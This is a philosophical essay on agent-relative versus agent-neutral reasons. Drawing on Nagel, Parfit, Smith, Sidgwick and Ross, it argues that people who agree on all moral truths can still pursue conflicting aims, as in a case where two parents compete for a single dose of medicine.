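# Agent-Relative Reasons: Why Agreement on Moral Truth Need Not Produce Shared Aims

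## What is an agent-relative reason, and how can an objective morality contain one?

An agent-relative reason is a reason for action whose general statement refers back to the person who has it. Suppose a father has a reason to buy a drug for his sick child that a stranger lacks, because the child is his. The father's reason is agent-relative. An agent-neutral reason is one whose general statement contains no such reference. For example, if a drug would relieve someone's pain, that counts in favour of providing it, whoever provides it and whoever has the pain. Philosophers also apply these terms to whole moral theories. Utilitarianism, on which everyone should do whatever most increases total welfare, contains only agent-neutral reasons. Egoism, on which each person should pursue his or her own welfare, contains only agent-relative ones. Ordinary morality seems to contain both.

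If the moral facts themselves give each agent special reason to favour certain people or projects, two agents could agree about all of those facts and still work for different outcomes. This would undercut the hope, which many people have, that everyone would want the same things if they knew the moral truth. To judge whether this is possible, we first need to see how a reason can be both relative to a person and objective, since the two words sound like opposites.

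Thomas Nagel distinguished agent-relative from agent-neutral reasons in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), where he called them "subjective" and "objective". Derek Parfit used the now-standard terms in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Nagel adopted them. Michael Ridge, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, sees an earlier case of the tension between the two in Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian who could not reconcile reasons of self-interest with reasons of general benevolence and called the result a "dualism of practical reason".

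### Reasons and realism

A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves the agent. Anna may have missed a meeting because she dreaded it, but that leaves open whether she had any good reason to stay away. Buckland, in *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, finds this account in T. M. Scanlon and in Parfit's later work, and points out that it is openly circular, since to count in favour of an act is just to give a reason for it. People who hold the view think a reason can't be defined in simpler terms. Other reasons can outweigh a normative reason, so "she has special reason to help her own son" does not mean that she should always put him first.

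*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel (1979) finds the beginnings of this view in ordinary deliberation. Someone with a headache thinks that it is a reason to take aspirin, that other people could see this, and that she would be mistaken to ignore it. Someone facing a hard choice assumes that there is an answer and that she may fail to find it.

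J. L. Mackie, the best-known critic of realism at the time, objected that values would have to be strange things, unlike anything else in the universe. Nagel replied that realism doesn't add any things to the universe. To say that pain is bad is to say that there is reason for anyone to want it to stop, and this claim can be true or false like others. Mackie answered that he doubted the reasons too, because we don't need them to explain anything that happens. Nagel thought this begged the question, since claims about reasons were never meant to explain events. This dispute can stay open here, because the question is what follows for people's aims if realism is true.

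A realist can hold that some reasons depend on desires. If Omar wants to become a first-rate pianist, he has a reason to practise, and he would lose that reason if he lost the ambition. But the principle that a person with such an ambition has reason to pursue it does not depend on Omar's attitudes or anyone else's.

### Nagel's formula

Nagel's 1970 test assumes that reasons are general. If something gives one person a reason, some principle would give the same sort of reason to anyone else in comparable circumstances. He wrote all these principles in one form. For any person *p* and any event *A*, if *A* has a certain feature *R*, then *p* has some reason to promote *A*, where promoting *A* includes simply doing it. Reasons differ only in *R*. A reason is agent-relative if the description of *R* refers to *p*, and agent-neutral if it does not.

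The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the test with a phone call. Ruth has reason to phone a friend because the call would make the friend happy. That sentence does not yet fix what kind of reason she has, since there are two principles that could lie behind it:

*For any p and any A: if A will make someone happy, p has reason to promote A.*

*For any p and any A: if A will make a friend of p's happy, p has reason to promote A.*

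On the principle about someone's happiness, *R* is "will make someone happy", which does not contain *p*, so the friendship does not matter in itself. Ruth would have just as much reason to phone a stranger if that would make him just as happy, and a passer-by who could bring about the call to her friend would have the same reason to do so as she has. On the principle about friends, *R* contains *p*, so Ruth's reason depends on the friendship. This principle gives her no reason to phone strangers, and it gives the passer-by no reason to bring about the call unless he is also a friend of the person called.

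So Ruth could have either a neutral or a relative reason to make the same call, with the same effect, and nobody could tell which from her explanation. To find out, one has to ask what she would have reason to do if the person she was calling were not her friend. Both principles may also be true, in which case Ruth has two reasons to phone and the passer-by has one.

Buckland states the two standard theories, egoism and utilitarianism, in the same form. For the egoist, *R* is "tends to benefit *p*", so each egoist has a relative reason to eat healthily. For the utilitarian, *R* is "tends to maximise total utility", which does not mention *p*. If a donation to charity has this feature, everyone who can make it has the same neutral reason to do so.

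A reference to the agent makes a reason agent-relative only when it does more than mark the act as one the agent can perform. Without this restriction, every reason might seem to pass the test, because every reason to do something is a reason for a person who is able to do it, and a full statement of the reason would mention that person. If a surprise party would cheer Jane up, for example, the reason Douglas has to throw one is that *his* throwing one would cheer her up. Parfit had already dismissed this sort of reference. Two people with one common aim may be in different positions, so that only one of them can do anything about it, and in that sense even agent-neutral reasons are relative.

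### Parfit's aims and Pettit's pronouns

As Adams (1989) reports in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, Parfit called a moral theory agent-neutral if it "gives" all agents common aims, and agent-relative if it "gives" different agents different aims. A theory gives someone an aim if a person who followed the theory would try to achieve it. The self-interest theory, for example, gives each person the aim that his or her own life go as well as possible. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* gives a moral example. If I must care for my family and you for yours, we have different aims. A theory on which parental care is valuable and everyone should promote it would give us a common aim.

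In Parfit's test, people have a common aim only if they aim at the same state of the world. Egoists don't, because the state that would satisfy one is not the state that would satisfy another. Buckland remarks that all egoists do, in a way, have the same aim, since each wants to maximise his own utility, but this means only that their aims fit the same description.

Parfit also applied the distinction to individual reasons, not just theories. An agent-neutral reason for one person must also be a reason for anyone else who can promote the same end, while an agent-relative reason may or may not be a reason for others. If Ruth's friend is also Omar's friend, Omar has a reason to phone her too, but only because of his own friendship with her.

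Philip Pettit offered a simpler criterion in 1987, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes. A reason is agent-relative if stating the reason itself, without any general principle, requires a pronoun that refers back to the person whose reason it is. In his examples, a person's reason for doing something is that he promised to do it, that it is in his interest, or that it would benefit his children. If no such pronoun is needed, the reason is agent-neutral.

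### Where the tests disagree

All three tests classify egoism, utilitarianism and Ruth's phone call the same way. Ridge argues that Nagel's and Parfit's tests coincide as long as every reason is a reason to promote something. In that case, a reason that does not mention the agent is a reason for everyone to promote the same outcome.

Korsgaard (1993) blames much of the trouble in twentieth-century ethics on the idea that the business of morality is to bring something about. Suppose she is right, and consider the principle that if an act would be a violent assault, that is a reason not to do it. The condition doesn't mention the agent, so the reason is agent-neutral in form. The principle applies to everyone, yet it gives no one a reason to reduce the number of assaults that other people commit, so it doesn't give people a shared outcome to pursue.

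A theory can also be agent-relative by the formal test without giving people conflicting ends. One example is a theory that tells people to maximise *expected* total happiness, rather than total happiness itself. The expectations are presumably the agent's, so the condition refers to the agent, which makes the theory agent-relative by the formal test. Ridge finds this surprising but sees no obvious way to block it. Two followers of the theory may well act differently because they have different evidence, but both care about everybody's happiness.

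John Broome and John Skorupski discussed a smaller puzzle, which Buckland tries to settle. There is one beer left at a party. Drinking it would benefit an agent who drinks it, and this gives each guest a reason to drink it. The reason looks neutral because the condition doesn't seem to refer to *p*, the person who has the reason. But each guest now aims to drink the beer himself, and only one can. Broome concluded that neutral reasons can only be reasons to promote events, not reasons to do acts. Buckland argues that the words "an agent" are ambiguous. If they mean the person who has the reason, the condition does refer to *p*, and the reason is the egoist's reason to benefit himself. If they mean some agent or other, everyone has reason to see to it that somebody gets the beer, and the conflict disappears. His solution seems right, and it also shows that the formal test is reliable only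 when the reason is stated precisely.

Pettit's criterion has its own problem. Some philosophers think that reasons are facts, and that the same fact can be stated with or without pronouns. On this view, the fact that a beer now would make *me* happy is the same as the fact that a beer at a particular time would make a man named MR happy. No reason would then need a pronoun, so even egoism would not count as agent-relative. Nagel's formula avoids this problem because it applies to the general principle, where *p* cannot be replaced by a name.

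Particularists would not accept Nagel's appeal to principles, because they hold that a consideration may be a reason in one situation and no reason at all in another. For example, the fact that something would give a man pleasure is usually a reason to do it, but it may be no reason if the pleasure is sadistic. Ridge builds the exception into the principle, so that the fact is a reason unless some other feature of the situation explains why it is not. One can then look for *p* in the principle as before.

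With that repair, the formal test is the best of the three definitions. It classifies egoism as agent-relative without first settling disputes about facts or objectivity. But it does not show whether people's aims conflict. A reason that is neutral in form may give people no common outcome to pursue, and an agent-relative reason may leave their aims compatible. To find out whether people's aims diverge in a particular case, we have to apply Parfit's test to it.

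### Autonomy, special obligations and constraints

Nagel eventually distinguished three kinds of agent-relative reasons. His 1979 lectures describe two, counting a person's close ties among his or her projects. *The View from Nowhere* (1986), which grew out of this work, treats those ties as a separate kind, according to the handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009).

*Reasons of autonomy* come from the projects and commitments that a person takes up. In Nagel's example, if someone has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop. If he badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, he has a reason to practise, perhaps as strong as his reason to be rid of the headache, but other people have little or no reason to care whether he does. Nagel distinguishes, roughly, as he admits, between desires that simply come over us, like the desire for pain to end, and desires that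 we adopt. A headache is plainly bad whatever one's values are, but playing all the Beethoven sonatas by heart has value only for someone who has taken up that ambition, though others can understand it without sharing it. Nagel does grant some neutral value to the pleasure of success and the pain of frustration, which matter a little to everyone, and to the general freedom to lead one's own life, which matters rather more. The lecturer objects in the handout that getting what one wants seems to be something that everybody values and nobody exactly chose to value, and doubts that Nagel has an independent argument for denying it neutral value.

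*Special obligations* are reasons that come from close relations to particular people, such as one's children. They are the most familiar agent-relative reasons, but Nagel was least sure of them. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, he was less confident that a purely neutral conception of value could not account for them.

*Deontological constraints* are reasons not to treat people in certain ways, even for a good purpose. Nagel asks his audience to imagine a car accident on a lonely winter road. The passengers are badly hurt, and the only nearby house has a car in its garage. The old woman who lives there is frightened and locks herself in the bathroom, leaving her small grandchild outside the door with the driver. If he twisted the child's arm, she might say where the keys are. Twisting the arm would be a much smaller evil than never getting the injured to a hospital, yet most people feel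 that more than the sum of harms matters here. Nagel explains what else matters by changing the case. Nobody would ask the driver to give up a comparable benefit to stop someone else from twisting a child's arm, so the reason has its full force only against his *doing* it himself.

Reasons of autonomy limit what people must do for the general good, and constraints limit what they may do for it. Constraints are harder to make sense of. The driver's reason depends on the child's interests and not on his own projects, so one would expect everybody to have the same reason to protect the child. Nagel calls this formally puzzling and says he is not certain that all of these reasons exist.

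Buckland goes further and denies that constraints are agent-relative. A man has a reason to care for a child because the child is *his*, and this reason disappears if the reference to him is removed, since "she is a child" is a different reason. But if his reason not to tell a lie is that it would be *his* lie, the reference to him is unnecessary, because the fact that it is a lie is reason enough. The prohibitions on lying and on killing the innocent are therefore neutral in form, he argues, while the duty to keep one's own promise is relative, like the duty to one's own child. Opponents such as David McNaughton and Piers Rawling reply that each agent has a special responsibility for his own violations. Buckland suspects them of assuming that a neutral reason must be a reason to minimise violations, so that any other reason has to count as relative.

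Buckland has a good case about the wording, but it hardly matters for the question of shared aims. Even a neutral "do not lie" requires Ruth and Omar each not to lie, without giving them a joint project of making lies rarer.

### One fact, different reasons

Special obligations show best how a relative reason can be part of an objective morality. Here is a principle of that kind, written in Nagel's pattern:

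*For any person p and any child y: if y is p's child, then p has special reason to care for y.*

Maria has a son, Leo, David has a daughter, Nina, and Ruth has no children. The principle that parents have special reason to care for their own children implies that Maria has special reason to care for Leo and that David has special reason to care for Nina. It gives Ruth no reason of this sort, but all three can accept the principle and both of its consequences. They can know the same moral facts, and each claim is true no matter who makes it. The principle gives them different things to do because they have different relationships to the children. Similarly, two drivers at a crossing may both accept the rule that one gives way to a vehicle on one's right, and the rule may require one of them to stop while the other drives on.

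This is consistent with realism. If the principle is true, its truth does not depend on anyone's opinion, and neither does the fact that Leo is Maria's son. She would have her reason even if she felt nothing for him, and others could rightly say that she was ignoring it.

Nagel supposes that each person has reason to want what is in his own interest. If something would be in Jones's interest and against Smith's, then Jones has reason to want it to happen and Smith has the same reason to want it not to happen. Nagel considers both reasons objective because someone who is neither Jones nor Smith can understand them.

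Relative and neutral reasons differ in what an onlooker takes on by accepting them. If she accepts that pain is bad in the neutral sense, she accepts that she has a reason to want it to stop, wherever it is. If she accepts that parents have special reason to care for their own children, she accepts a claim about what Maria and David should do, but she has such a reason herself only if she has a child. Nagel adds that she need not even want people in general to act on such reasons. She might believe that Jones has reason to pursue his interest and still strongly hope that he doesn't.

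Realism does not imply that there are relative reasons. Something that seems like a reason to a person may, from a detached view, turn out to be a reason for her, a reason for everyone, or no reason at all. Nagel thinks the only way to decide is to ask which of these is most reasonable to believe. In 1970 he argued that every relative reason must have a neutral reason behind it, but he later gave up that argument. He also allows for motives that cannot be fully understood from a detached view. For example, he does not think people who want to run twenty-six miles without stopping are irrational, but he says he can make no sense of their reasons from outside.

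### Relativism, universality and internal reasons

The word "relative" can lead readers to confuse agent-relative reasons with *appraiser relativism*, the view that the same moral claim can be true when one person makes it and false when another does. An appraiser relativist may hold that "David was wrong to neglect Nina" is true when Maria says it and false when someone with different standards does. For a believer in agent-relative reasons, "David has special reason to care for Nina" is either true or false, whoever says it. The reason is relative to the person who would act, not to the person who judges. So a realist has to reject appraiser relativism but is free to accept agent-relative reasons. Conversely, an appraiser relativist in a circle of strict utilitarians might say it is true "for us" that all reasons are agent-neutral.

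Pettit argues in the later paper *Non-consequentialism and universalizability* that people who reject consequentialism have to take a "surprisingly relativistic stance". They already say that "this would benefit my children" gives a reason to the speaker alone. Pettit claims that, if they want their moral judgements to be universalizable, they must say the same of the conclusion, "this is the right thing to do". David could then agree that Maria's choice is right without this giving him any reason to want her to make it. That is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks that calling an act right is already a way of supporting it. The relativity is still to the agent, because Maria and David agree about which choice is right for her.

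Agent-relative reasons can also be *universal*, meaning that someone who judges that Maria has a reason must judge the same of anyone in relevantly similar circumstances. Egoism meets this requirement: if Jones ought to look after himself because it is in his interest, so ought Smith. The universality of moral judgements therefore does not by itself show that moral reasons are the same for all, an inference that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to R. M. Hare. Nor does an agent-relative principle have to name anyone. "Everyone should promote his or her own welfare" is agent-relative because it gives each person a different aim. "Everyone should promote Caesar's welfare" is agent-neutral, even though it names one man, because it gives everyone, including Caesar, the same aim.

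Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, distinguished *internal* reasons, which depend on some connection to a person's own desires, commitments and other motives, from *external* ones, which would hold without any such connection. Agent-relative reasons can be external. If the fact that an act would meet the agent's own biological needs is a reason for her to do it, the reason is relative because the needs are hers, and external because she may not care about them. The principle about parents likewise applies to Maria whether or not Leo matters to her. Confusingly, Nagel draws the internal/external distinction differently, and counts a reason as internal if it depends on the interest or desire of anyone at all. A stranger's pain gives us a reason that is internal in Nagel's sense and may well be external in Williams's.

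*Justifying Reasons, Motivating Reasons, and Agent Relativism in Ethics* (Tilley 2004) uses "agent relativism" for the view that whether a person morally ought to do something depends on her desires or interests. Despite its name, this view is close to Williams's and far from Nagel's. It would excuse an indifferent parent. A realist who believes in agent-relative reasons can say that David owes Nina his care no matter how little he wants to give it, and that Maria does not have David's reason to help Nina, even if she very much wants to help.

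## If everyone accepted the same moral truths, how could their aims still conflict?

Suppose Maria's son Leo and David's daughter Nina catch the same dangerous infection. The pharmacy has one dose of the drug that cures it, half a dose does nothing, and no more will arrive in time. Each parent sets out to get the dose for their own child. Both accept that parents have special reason to care for their own children, and both know the other child is just as ill. Each can grant that the other is doing what a parent in that position should do, but they both still try to get to the pharmacy first.

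The case fits a general argument:

1. All agents accept the same true moral principles, and they agree about the relevant facts.
2. Some of these principles are agent-relative, and they give different agents reason to bring about different outcomes.
3. Each agent acts on the reasons that he or she has, and gives each reason its proper weight.
4. In some situations, the outcomes that different agents have most reason to bring about cannot all occur.
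5. So in those situations agents pursue incompatible outcomes, although none of them has a false belief or ignores a reason.

Steps 1 and 3 are concessions to anyone who hopes that moral knowledge would unite people. They rule out ignorance, error and weakness of will, so any remaining conflict must have another source. Step 2 is the controversial one, and philosophers who think that all reasons are ultimately agent-neutral will reject it.

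Step 4 requires both scarcity and relative reasons strong enough to affect what people should do. If a doctor could use the single dose to make enough medicine for the whole village, the neutral reason to let her have it would presumably outweigh both parents' special reasons, and they would agree to hand it over. In the original case the neutral reasons are evenly balanced, since one child will live either way, so even slight partiality is enough to set the parents against each other.

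Maria might think less of David if he stayed at home, and still want him to arrive too late. The parents may also agree on how to settle the matter. If morality includes a rule that people with equal claims should draw lots, both will go to the draw and neither will snatch the dose. That would make their conflict much less dangerous, but Maria will hope that Leo wins and David will hope that Nina does. They share the aim of keeping to the rule and disagree about which result they want from it. (In some other cases, mutual partiality leaves everyone worse off by his or her own standards, which raises a separate objection to it.)

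### Weak motives and mere permissions

People who agree about morality can also clash because some of them do not act on what they believe. Suppose David accepts the rule about drawing lots but panics and takes the dose. He and Maria are now in conflict because he broke a rule he accepts. Depression or apathy can also leave someone with the right moral beliefs but no inclination to act on them, and so could a settled indifference to morality among future people. In all these cases someone fails to act on their moral beliefs, so step 3 is false. Better motivation would remove these conflicts, but not the original one over the medicine, where both parents are already responding to their reasons as they should.

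Morality may also leave people free to want different things. Ruth wants to turn an empty plot into a vegetable garden, and Omar wants to build a music room there. No moral principle favours either plan, and if Ruth lost interest in gardening, she could drop hers without ignoring any moral reason. But if Maria gave up on the dose because she couldn't be bothered to walk to the pharmacy, she would be ignoring a reason that she has whether or not she feels like acting on it.

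Some philosophers think that morality permits parents to favour their own children but does not require it. If they are right, the medicine case is more like the dispute over the plot. People who agreed on the moral truth would still have different aims, but only because morality allowed them to. The central argument is for the stronger claim that the moral truth itself can give people opposing aims.

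### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

Charles Stevenson, an American philosopher writing in the 1930s and 1940s, distinguished disagreement in belief, where people's beliefs cannot all be true, from disagreement in attitude, where their desires cannot all be satisfied. Maria and David share all the relevant beliefs but disagree in attitude about who should get the dose.

Stevenson was an *emotivist*. According to the Princeton philosopher Michael Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, emotivists held that a fundamental moral judgement expresses a desire about how the world is to be, not a belief about how it is. In Smith's example, someone favours democracy because she thinks it leads to more pleasure and less pain. Evidence about its effects could change her mind. But if her opponent does not care about pleasure and pain, the emotivist thinks no argument can show that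 either of them is mistaken, and only non-rational persuasion could bring them to agree. Smith reports that this view came to seem incredible after the Second World War, because it reduced the moral disagreement between the Allies and the Nazis to a difference in what they wanted.

A realist can use Stevenson's distinction without accepting his theory. For an emotivist, a clash of fundamental desires about how people are to act is a moral disagreement. A realist who believes in agent-relative reasons can say that Maria and David have opposed desires but no moral disagreement. People can also disagree about morality while wanting the same thing. A utilitarian and a Kantian may both want David to keep a promise but give incompatible explanations of why he should.

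Argument fails to end the clash for different reasons in the two theories. The emotivist thinks that fundamental moral judgements are neither true nor false, so argument cannot establish them. In the medicine case there is a moral truth, but both parents already believe it, so neither has anything left to prove to the other. They can still queue, bargain or draw lots. The realist can still find fault in other conflicts, for example by saying that the Nazis had false moral beliefs and would have given up some of their aims if they had accepted the truth.

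### How much conflict?

The medicine case is extreme because nobody can divide the dose. In an invented example with invented numbers, two groups must share 100 units of a divisible good. Both accept the same agent-relative principle, that each group should give full weight to its own good and a weight of *w*, from 0 to 1, to the other group's good. The groups are impartial if *w* is 1, and each cares only about itself if *w* is 0.

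Suppose that value is *logarithmic*, which means that each doubling of a group's share adds the same amount of value, so that extra units matter less and less. A group that keeps *x* units then tries to maximise

ln *x* + *w* ln(100 − *x*).

This is greatest when one more unit is worth as much to the group itself as to the other group after weighting, so 1/*x* = *w*/(100 − *x*), which gives *x* = 100/(1 + *w*). Each group wants 66.7 units for itself at *w* = 0.5 and 52.6 at *w* = 0.9.

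Suppose instead that value is *linear*, so each unit adds the same amount however many a group already has. A unit the group keeps is worth 1 to it, and a unit it gives away is worth *w*. If *w* is below 1, the group wants all 100 units, even if *w* is 0.99.

| | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic: units each group wants | 66.7 | 52.6 |
| Logarithmic: cost of an even split | 8% | 0.3% |
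| Linear: units each group wants | 100 | 100 |
| Linear: cost of an even split | 25% | 5% |

The "cost" rows show how much each group minds an even split. They give the percentage of its share in its favourite division that a group could lose before it was no better off, by its own standards, than with 50 units each. At *w* = 0.9 with linear value, both groups want everything, but the figure is only 5 per cent for each, so they may have little reason to fight.

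The shape of the value function also affects whether the groups agree about anything. With logarithmic value and *w* = 0.5, if one group held 90 units, both groups would want to move units to the other until the richer group was down to 66.7. With linear value, they would disagree about every transfer, because each unit one group gains is a loss by the other group's standards.

The size of the conflict depends on how strong the partiality is and on the shape of the value function. Mild partiality about goods of which people can have enough, such as food, creates little conflict. The conflict could be much more serious if groups are partial about something of which each additional unit adds as much value as the last. We can't tell which situation we are in just from the principle that each group may have reason to favour itself.

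### Would fully rational agents want the same things?

Smith once defended a view that seems to leave no room for such conflicts among ideal people. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he argued that there are normative reasons only if all fully rational agents would converge in their *intrinsic desires*, the things they want for their own sake. A fully rational agent, in his sense, has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, deliberates correctly, is free of depression and apathy, and has a coherent and unified set of desires.

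Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, explains why he required convergence among *all possible* beings whose desires are beyond rational criticism. He wanted an objective morality that did not depend on mysterious non-natural facts. Coherence alone would not provide it, because two people can have perfectly coherent desires for different things. Agreement among everyone who exists would not provide it either. If they all wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible, their agreement would be an accident, and the moral facts would have been different if they had wanted something else.

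Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, doubts that reasons require rational people's desires to converge. Smith had argued that, without convergence, "reason" would mean *reason for me* when I use the word and *reason for you* when you do, so we would talk past each other. Sobel points out that you and I can still argue about whether a third person, Anna, has a reason to do something, and mean the same thing by it. Smith had also argued that desires which vary among rational people are arbitrary, and that arbitrary desires cannot give reasons. Sobel replies that his preference for chocolate ice cream is arbitrary in this sense but still gives him a reason to choose chocolate. Both replies seem to show that people can have real reasons without wanting the same things. They do not show that moral reasons could rest on arbitrary desires, which was Smith's main worry.

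### Two readings of convergence

It also matters what would count as convergence, and Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, points out that Smith's book leaves this unclear. Two runners who both want to win a race have the same aim only in the way that all egoists do, because one is satisfied if *she* wins and the other if *he* does.

On one reading, ideal agents all want the same outcome. If it is desirable that the gymnast Simone Biles win the gold medal, every fully rational person wants her to win. Biles would think of this as "my winning" and others would think of it as "her winning", but they would all hope for the same result. People would then share aims, and the central argument would fail, at least for fully rational agents.

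The view that people have reason to do whatever is desirable from everyone's point of view cannot account for a parent's special reason to save his or her own child. Howard imagines two parents who see their children drowning when there is only one life preserver. If each parent has a special reason to save his or her own child, then on this view each child's rescue must be more desirable than the other's, which is impossible. One could say that the two rescues are equally desirable, as a bystander would, but then neither parent has a special reason.

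On the other reading, which Sobel takes to be Smith's, ideal agents converge on desires with the same self-referring content, which philosophers call *de se* content. If you and I each want the larger slice of cake for ourselves, we have the same self-referring desire but want different states of the world. Even egoists would have converged completely in this sense.

Smith's own examples support Sobel's reading. In the 1994 book, he imagines someone on a beach with two strangers drowning on his left and his own child drowning on his right. Smith counts both the reason to save people in general and the reason "to save my child in particular" as normative reasons. If the second reading is correct, Smith's requirement does not undermine the central argument. Maria and David could be fully rational, share the desire that *my child* get the medicine, and race each other to the pharmacy.

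Smith's treatment of tastes has a similar result. He prefers beer to wine, but he did not think that other people's preference for wine prevented convergence, because he treated a person's preferences as part of her circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that he would have reason to go to the wine bar if he preferred wine, so everyone can agree about what to want in each set of circumstances. One could treat parenthood the same way. David can agree that, if he were Leo's parent, he should want Leo to have the dose. But he is Nina's parent, and this agreement does not give him Maria's aim.

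Even this sort of convergence would be hard to achieve. Sobel borrows the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, because he is happy to eat it in a situation where he likes it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be. Sobel argues that fully rational agents would have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then share all the same ideals, including personal ones that have nothing to do with morality. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, while others regard this as a matter of taste. It is hard to see why full information and coherence would make them agree.

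Howard tries to combine Smith's two commitments by changing what has value. He suggests that an *aim*, such as saving my child, can be more worthy of desire than another aim that picks out the same event. Suppose you see your child in the water, and a trick of the light makes you seem to see two children, yours and a stranger's. Saving "my child" and saving "the stranger's child" would be the same rescue, but the first aim is more worthy of your desire. Howard claims that this aim is worthy of desire without qualification, not just relative to you. But only you can adopt it, because only you can think of the child as *mine* in the required first-personal way.

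This may reconcile agent-relative reasons with a single, shared standard of value, but the parents' aims still conflict. Each could agree that the other has an excellent aim, but both would still try to get the life-preserver for their own child.

### What Smith thinks now

Smith has since concluded that his 1994 argument for convergence fails. He had expected people's beliefs about what is desirable to converge as they became better at moral argument and as religion lost its influence. He thought their desires would then converge too, because a rational person's desires follow her beliefs about what is desirable. As a counterexample, he now imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who are thinly disguised versions of the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each considers all of the other's arguments and finds what seem to him good grounds for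 rejecting them. They end up with different sets of beliefs and desires, each of which is coherent.

If careful reasoners disagree, at least one of them may have started from bad premises. But Smith can't say that good premises are the ones that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because he defined that truth by what ideal reasoners would converge on. In 1994 he tried to disqualify reasoners guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he could not explain these faults without first assuming which conclusions were correct. This is also a problem for anyone who expects step 1 of the central argument to come true, since careful reasoning may not even lead people to the same principles.

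Smith's new argument starts from what makes someone an agent, namely the capacities to find out what the world is like and to satisfy her desires in it. A better agent has and uses these capacities more reliably, and an ideal agent would not depend on luck to keep them. But an agent's capacities are vulnerable to other people and to her own earlier choices, since she might have neglected or sabotaged herself. Smith concludes that ideal agents must live among other ideal agents, and that all of them must have two intrinsic desires: that everyone have these capacities, which he shortens to the desire that everyone "be helped", and not to interfere with anyone's use of them. Ideal agents may otherwise want whatever they like, and Smith now thinks he was wrong to ask for more convergence than that.

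The weakest step is from what an agent needs to what she must want. Ruth's capacities are clearly safer if other people want to help her, but it is less clear why she is defective *as an agent* if she does not want to help them. Smith answers that a theory of reasons is better if it makes ideal agents more secure in doing what they have reason to do, and that his theory does so. Someone who thinks reasons depend only on a person's own desires may not accept that test. Smith postpones arguing that his account of ideal agents is the best one.

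Smith is explicit that only one of the two desires he ascribes to all ideal agents refers back to the agent. The desire that everyone be helped is agent-neutral, and it gives all ideal agents a shared aim. The desire not to interfere is agent-relative, because each agent wants that *she herself* not interfere. In his 2018 lecture *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, Smith explains the difference with a person's concern for her own future. Someone who wanted to minimise interference overall would be indifferent between interfering with her later self now and letting her later self interfere to the same extent. Someone who wants not to interfere would not be indifferent, and would sometimes have to let her later self make her own mistakes.

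The desire not to interfere refers back to the agent, but it causes little conflict because everyone can refrain from interfering at the same time. Conflict is much more likely to come from the desires that ideal agents merely happen to have. Smith also admits that the weights of helping, not interfering and doing as one likes are vague. He expects people to need social rules to make these weights definite enough to live by.

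Smith does not discuss the medicine case, but his theory has clear implications for it. The desire that everyone be helped does not favour Leo or Nina. The desire not to interfere does not settle the matter either, because it protects only those desires that people can satisfy without interfering with others, and neither parent can get the dose without frustrating the other. That leaves Maria's love for Leo and David's love for Nina. On Smith's view, love of this kind gives a person a non-moral reason, which an ideal agent could lack. Morality would then permit the parents' conflict, as it does the dispute over the empty plot. Smith's view would also imply that a father who felt nothing for his daughter had no more reason to help her than to help any other child, except perhaps where a social rule gave him the job. A realist who believes in special obligations will reject that result.

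## What could justify favouring one's own projects and family?

In the medicine case, Maria and David have conflicting moral aims only if parents have special reason to favour their own children. A *neutralist*, who thinks that all reasons are ultimately agent-neutral, can say that Maria loves Leo more than she loves Nina, and that this explains what she does without justifying it. Several philosophers who believed in objective moral truth have still concluded that some partiality is justified, though they disagree about how much and why.

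### From Sidgwick to Broad

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick reluctantly concluded that it is reasonable for each person to be specially concerned with their own happiness. It was as clear to him as any axiom of arithmetic that he ought to do whatever he believed would most promote universal happiness. But he also thought the distinction between one person and another was real and fundamental, and he did not see how anyone could prove it irrelevant to what a person should ultimately aim at.

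Cottingham observes in *Ethics of self concern* that if someone destroyed my brain, the universe would go on and other people would still have feelings, but from my own perspective all sensation and thought would be gone. This makes self-concern easy to understand, but it doesn't quite show that self-concern is reasonable, since a neutralist can point out that there are billions of such perspectives and that mine is special only to me.

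Duty and self-interest usually recommend the same acts. Where they don't, Sidgwick thought that practical reason would be "divided against itself" and would no longer move us either way, so the stronger of our non-rational impulses would decide. The conflict would disappear if God rewarded people for doing their duty and punished them for neglecting it, because promoting the general happiness would then always be in everyone's interest. Sidgwick wanted this to be true, but he knew that many human desires are disappointed, and he had no intuition that virtue is rewarded. He left open whether we might assume it anyway to make ethics coherent, just as we may have to assume things about nature that we can't prove.

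Even if God rewarded people for promoting the general happiness, they would not share an ultimate aim. Each believer would promote it as a means to his or her own happiness, and would lose that motive if the rewards stopped.

Sidgwick's dualism also leaves out the family. It recognises only reasons to promote one's own good and reasons to promote everyone's good, so Maria has special reason to save Leo only because losing him would make *her* miserable. In *Three Methods and a Dualism*, Skorupski asks why Sidgwick ended with a dualism when he had distinguished three methods of ethics. Sidgwick based egoism and impartial benevolence on practical reason, but not the third method, intuitionism, which relies on common-sense rules about matters such as promises and family duties.

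In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross defended a version of the method that Sidgwick left out. He complained that utilitarians recognise only one morally important relation between me and my neighbours, namely that I might be able to benefit them. But a neighbour may also be my creditor, my wife, my friend or someone I have made a promise to. Ross thought each of these relations is the basis of a *prima facie duty*, a duty that holds unless a weightier one overrides it.

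Suppose I can keep a promise to one person, which would do him 1,000 units of good, or break it and do 1,001 units of good to someone else. Ross stipulated that the other consequences are equally good, so damage to trust can't be the reason to keep the promise. He thought it plain that I should keep it, although a much larger difference might justify breaking it. He was also a firm moral realist who believed that principles of this kind are as much part of the nature of the universe as the axioms of geometry.

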